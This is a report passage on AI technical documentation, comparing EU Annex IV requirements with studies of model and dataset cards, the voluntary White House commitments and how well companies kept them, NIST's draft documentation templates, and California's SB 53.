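Nobody can yet measure how well companies complete Annex IV files, because the files are usually confidential and not yet compulsory. The closest public evidence comes from model and dataset cards.

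*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. Only about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, often superficially, and a similar share mentioned out-of-scope uses. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone, which makes the cards hard to compare automatically.

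The researchers scored these cards on 11 categories they had found in the cards. In a second exercise, they used Annex IV as one of two starting points for a framework, which they applied to 50 models. Three language models voted on whether public information covered each item. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. These scores do not measure compliance with Annex IV, because the framework and the Annex cover different things. The framework gives 45% of the marks to safety tests and severe risks, including biological weapons and deception, which the Annex does not mention. It has no item for human oversight or monitoring after release, which the Annex requires.

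Dataset cards look worse. *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain* (Kapitsaki, 2026) analysed 11,682 Hugging Face datasets and found that very few of their cards named the data sources or explained how the dataset was made. Every dataset in the sample had a card and at least 500 downloads, so the average dataset is probably documented even less well. In an earlier study described by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had documentation, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. If the screening company trained on a public collection of CVs, it would probably have to investigate for itself where the data came from.

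### Templates and automated checks

*TechOps* offers companies three linked templates, for data, models and complete applications. Each team fills in the part it knows and refers to the other documents for the rest. The screening company would write one document for its CVs, one for any model it fine-tuned and one for the product. It would save each version permanently, so an investigator could later see what the company knew when it rejected an applicant.

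The researchers tried the templates on three real cases: a dataset of skin tones, a model that finds the outline of a person in a photo, and a safety system for construction sites. The entry for the outline model is a good example. It reported that the model worked about equally well across genders and skin tones but less well for some body shapes. The error was smaller than a trained person typically makes with a tape measure, but the entry warned that it could grow as other parts of a system processed the result, and recommended testing the whole product.

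They also interviewed 15 practitioners and legal researchers. Thirteen did not know what documentation the Act required. Many feared that the templates would overwhelm people responsible for a single task. Developers wanted software to record the information automatically as they worked. None of the 15 was a regulator, so the interviews don't show whether an authority would accept the completed templates. The researchers acknowledge that documentation this thorough takes a lot of time and may be hard to maintain.

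Authorities will have a similar problem when they read the documentation. Marino and colleagues tested whether language models could help. They had a model write 120 excerpts from technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, including some for hiring. Each excerpt dealt with one article of the Act, such as the article on data or the one on human oversight. Three people with legal training and ten language models then rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply.

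The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the human experts' median rating on all but 7 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini was too lenient, rating 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did. Much stronger models have come out since, but a better model cannot fix disagreement among the experts. They agreed only moderately (0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and gave one credit-scoring excerpt ratings of 1, 5 and 5. With few standards and no court rulings, there was often no settled answer for a model to match. Companies might also learn to write files that get high ratings from the model.

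The experts gave the excerpts a median plausibility rating of 4 out of 5, although the systems described did not exist. An inspector therefore cannot tell from the text of a complete, consistent file alone whether the tests took place or the figures are right. Even if the screening company's 82% is correct, it is based on 2,000 past applications, and the system may do worse on next year's applicants or at a different employer. A complete file also does not settle whether 82% is good enough, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number.

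To find out more, an authority would have to examine the system itself. The Act as adopted in 2024 lets authorities inspect the test data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. DIGITALEUROPE has argued for removing the provisions on source code where they add burden without improving safety.

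## Publishing model documentation in the United States

In July 2023, two years before the EU published its Code of Practice, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would report publicly on their new models. The main American texts are mostly voluntary and cover public documentation, whereas EU rules require companies to give most documentation to authorities and business customers.

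### What companies promised the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight commitments on safety, security and trust. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI as joining in September. Apple signed in July 2024.

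The sixth commitment is close to a promise to publish model cards. In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agreed to publish a report for each significant new release, covering:

- the safety evaluations they ran, including tests for dangerous capabilities where they could responsibly disclose them
- limitations serious enough to affect where people should use the model
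- the model's effects on societal risks, such as fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing of whether the model was fit for release.

The list does not include training data. The scope clause is a bigger restriction, because where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that this excluded every model no more capable than GPT-4.

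The clause is also unclear about what "current" means. If it means July 2023, the invented 73-billion-parameter model would probably be in scope, because models of that size have since overtaken GPT-4. If it means the day of release, a model needs a report only if it is more powerful than every other model on the market, so a company whose models were always second-best would never have to write one.

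The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed the benchmark from the industry's most advanced models to the company's own. It covers models more powerful than the most advanced one the company has already produced. If the model company had signed this version, it would have to report on its 73-billion-parameter model as long as that was its best so far, however far ahead its competitors were. It would not have to report on a smaller, cheaper model released a month later, even if many more people used it.

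### Whether the companies kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight commitments, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 results, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. One of the researchers, Rishi Bommasani, also helped lead the EU Code's Transparency chapter.

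Seven of the indicators concern public reporting. The average here was better, at 64%, but it conceals a large difference between the easy and the difficult parts of a report:

| What the company reported | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Societal risks | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

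Every company described what its model could do, which also helps market the model. Nearly all listed inappropriate uses, which they probably had legal reasons to do anyway. Adobe got the point for this because its user guidelines list prohibited uses. Far fewer companies published anything that might reflect badly on their model. Amazon, for example, described its adversarial testing but not the results.

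Anthropic was the only company to get all seven points. OpenAI had the highest overall score but missed the points for limitations and appropriate uses, two of the most basic parts of a model card. Wang and colleagues counted limitations only if they were specific to the model, so a general warning that AI makes mistakes did not count.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. This distinction matters a lot for commitments such as protecting model weights, because companies never promised to publish what they did and may have good reasons not to. It matters less for public reporting, because a company can keep that commitment only by making its reports public.

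A zero does not prove that a company broke its commitment. The researchers may have missed a document, since companies often bury or remove old pages. They scored each company's flagship model, and the scope clause may not have covered all of those models. Apple had also signed only five months before the cut-off. Some scores of one are also generous. Companies with no audio or image models, including Anthropic, automatically received all four points for watermarking, which raised the overall average.

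Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as sufficient evidence, fit each company's role in the supply chain, and let the public check the results. Six months after signing, for example, a company might publish a report explaining what it did about each commitment. These changes are sensible, but precise commitments are easier to break, so some companies might refuse to sign them.

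President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the companies' commitments were separate and remained in place. They last, by their own terms, until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The White House never set up a way to monitor the commitments, so the change of administration made little formal difference to them.

The commitments have become less visible, however. In March 2025, People of Color in Tech (2025) reported that Anthropic had removed them from its website. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the removal was unintentional and that the company still followed the commitments. The public reports section of Anthropic's transparency page, in its July 2026 version, cites pledges made through the G7 and at the Seoul AI summit, but not the White House commitments. Anthropic still publishes a card or an addendum for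 each new model family.

### NIST's framework

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework is for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Under GOVERN 1.4, the organisation sets transparent policies and procedures for managing risk. Under MEASURE 2.8, it examines and documents risks related to transparency and accountability, and under MEASURE 2.9, it explains, validates and documents its model and interprets the output in context.

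None of these items lists fields to fill in, so two companies could both follow the framework and produce documents that a customer would struggle to compare. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The three items above don't mention these subjects.

### The draft templates

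NIST proposed a more specific format in July 2026. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out one template for datasets and another for models. A company can use them even if it keeps the dataset or model private. The templates' requirements apply only to companies that choose to claim that their documentation conforms to them.

| Field | Dataset template | Model template |
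|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Optional |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Optional |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | Not included |
| Design | Not included | Optional |
| Training | Not included | Optional |
| Evaluation | Optional | Optional |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Optional |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

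A company should normally fill in a recommended field, but its document still conforms if the field is blank. The model template therefore encourages companies more strongly to describe their internal policies than to publish test results.

NIST kept the templates loose to suit any organisation and any kind of AI. The detail goes into "profiles", which anyone can write for a particular industry, type of model or region. A profile can add fields, set conditions and make optional fields compulsory, but it cannot relax the template's own requirements. For example, a profile for medical datasets would probably require a privacy policy, while one for pictures of stars would not. Recruitment companies could write a profile that required test results for each group of applicants.

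The draft includes a default profile for datasets and one for models. Suppose the model company calls its model Example-73B, licenses it to customers, has set no retirement date and does not require users to credit it. Its entries could look like this:

| Field | Template minimum | Default profile minimum | Default profile with recommended entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Example-73B, version 1.0 | The same, plus "text model with 73 billion parameters" and "documentation version 1" | Also the developer, release date, contact address and where to get the model |
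| Intended use | Nothing | Nothing | Summarising and drafting text; unsuitable uses that customers might try |
| Usage rights | Nothing | Licence terms | Licence terms and how to pay |
| Design | Nothing | Nothing | Main features of the architecture |
| Training | Nothing | Nothing | A record of each training dataset |
| Evaluation | Nothing | Nothing | Test methods, test datasets, scores and weaknesses |
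| Maintenance | Nothing | Nothing | How the company monitors the model and handles new versions |
| Governance | Nothing | Nothing | Who checked the documentation, and when |

The minimum document contains only a name and a version number. The default profile adds a short description, the licence and a number for the document itself. A company could publish either and truthfully claim conformance if it specified whether it meant the template or the profile. The screening company could not learn from either document whether the model was suitable for reading CVs.

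The last column would be much more useful to it, because it includes test results and known weaknesses. The EU's Model Documentation Form has no field for these, though it does cover computation and energy use, which the default profile does not. The draft allows a certification scheme to make the recommended fields compulsory, which could close much of the gap.

Even the fuller version can omit the two most distinctive parts of the original model card, because results broken down by group and out-of-scope uses are optional in the default profile. The rules for datasets are stricter. If a dataset has a defined purpose, its provider must report how it checked that the data was suitable. If people have publicly traced harm to the dataset or a similar one, the provider must also publish a risk analysis. For a model, the test results and risk analysis are only recommended. It seems the rules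 should be stricter for models instead, since many customers will use a model without ever seeing its training data.

### How much to publish

Amironesei and Dunietz advise companies to start documenting a model while they are still designing it, and to update the record as they go. The people who did each piece of work should describe it, and a "documentarian" should coordinate them without having to write everything. For example, the data team might record its sources in the first month, and the testers might add results a year later.

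Their draft also describes several trade-offs. Details about training data can help a customer judge a model but can also expose personal information about the people in the data. Test results can help attackers as well as customers. A longer document is harder for the public to understand and harder to keep up to date. Continuous documentation produces better records but takes more staff time. A company can deal with some of these problems by writing separate versions for different readers, but it then has more documents to maintain.

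NIST lets companies settle these trade-offs according to their own objectives. This is realistic for a voluntary text, but a company and its readers are most likely to disagree about what to publish when the information is embarrassing. A company could leave out a poor result on bias and argue that publishing it would confuse people or reveal too much about its methods. Industry has been more worried about having to disclose too much. In response to an earlier outline, BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies, asked NIST to protect sensitive proprietary information and adopt a tiered approach to transparency.

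### Why the draft leaves out complete systems

The templates cover a model's architecture and parameters, but not the software around it, such as the screening company's interface or any separate filter the model company runs to block harmful answers.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil-society group, objected to this when NIST published its outline in 2025. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* summarises CDT's argument that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, so separate documents about the data and the model will miss them. CDT added that it had found several research frameworks for documenting systems. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, by CDT researchers Winecoff and Bogen (2024), had earlier analysed 37 documentation frameworks and 21 studies of their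 use.

NIST's outline, the *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), excluded system documentation because it involves many more considerations and researchers have studied it less thoroughly. The July 2026 draft also leaves systems to future work. NIST adds that it could find no principled way to include some components, such as filters, without including the whole system.

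NIST is probably right about the state of the research, given Micheli and colleagues' review. But companies cannot wait for the research to mature. The screening company must document its whole product under Annex IV by December 2027, and NIST's templates will help it only with the parts about data and models. Leaving out filters can also mislead readers. If the model company tests its model with the filter on, the results may make the model look much safer than it is when a customer runs it without the filter.

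On other points, the July draft is closer to what CDT wanted. CDT had asked NIST to distinguish between data for initial training, fine-tuning and testing, and the default profile has places to record each. It had asked for a definition of robustness that covered both deliberate attacks and unfamiliar conditions, and the robustness field now mentions both. CDT had also complained that governance received too little attention, and governance is now the only recommended field in the basic model template.

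### From NIST draft to international standard

The document is the first from NIST's "Zero Drafts" project, which aims to speed up the writing of AI standards and involve more people, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST accepted comments on the July draft until 16 September 2026 and plans to publish a final version.

NIST will then submit the text to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. If INCITS/AI proposes the text as a new project and SC 42 accepts it, NIST will be one participant among many, so the required fields could change considerably. ISO standards typically take about three years to develop.

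The result would still be voluntary, and it would have no special status under the AI Act unless the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard.

### American rules that are binding

Some American rules go further than these voluntary texts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report with each new such model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on use, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The model company used 6.6 × 10^24 operations, about a fifteenth of the threshold, so it would not have to publish a report. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to curb states' ability to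 regulate AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however, and in July 2026 Anthropic still described one of its published safety frameworks as its means of complying with SB 53. The federal government also has influence as a customer, but only over companies that sell to it. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued Memo M-26-04, which directs agencies buying language models to obtain documentation from the seller, such as model cards and an acceptable use policy.
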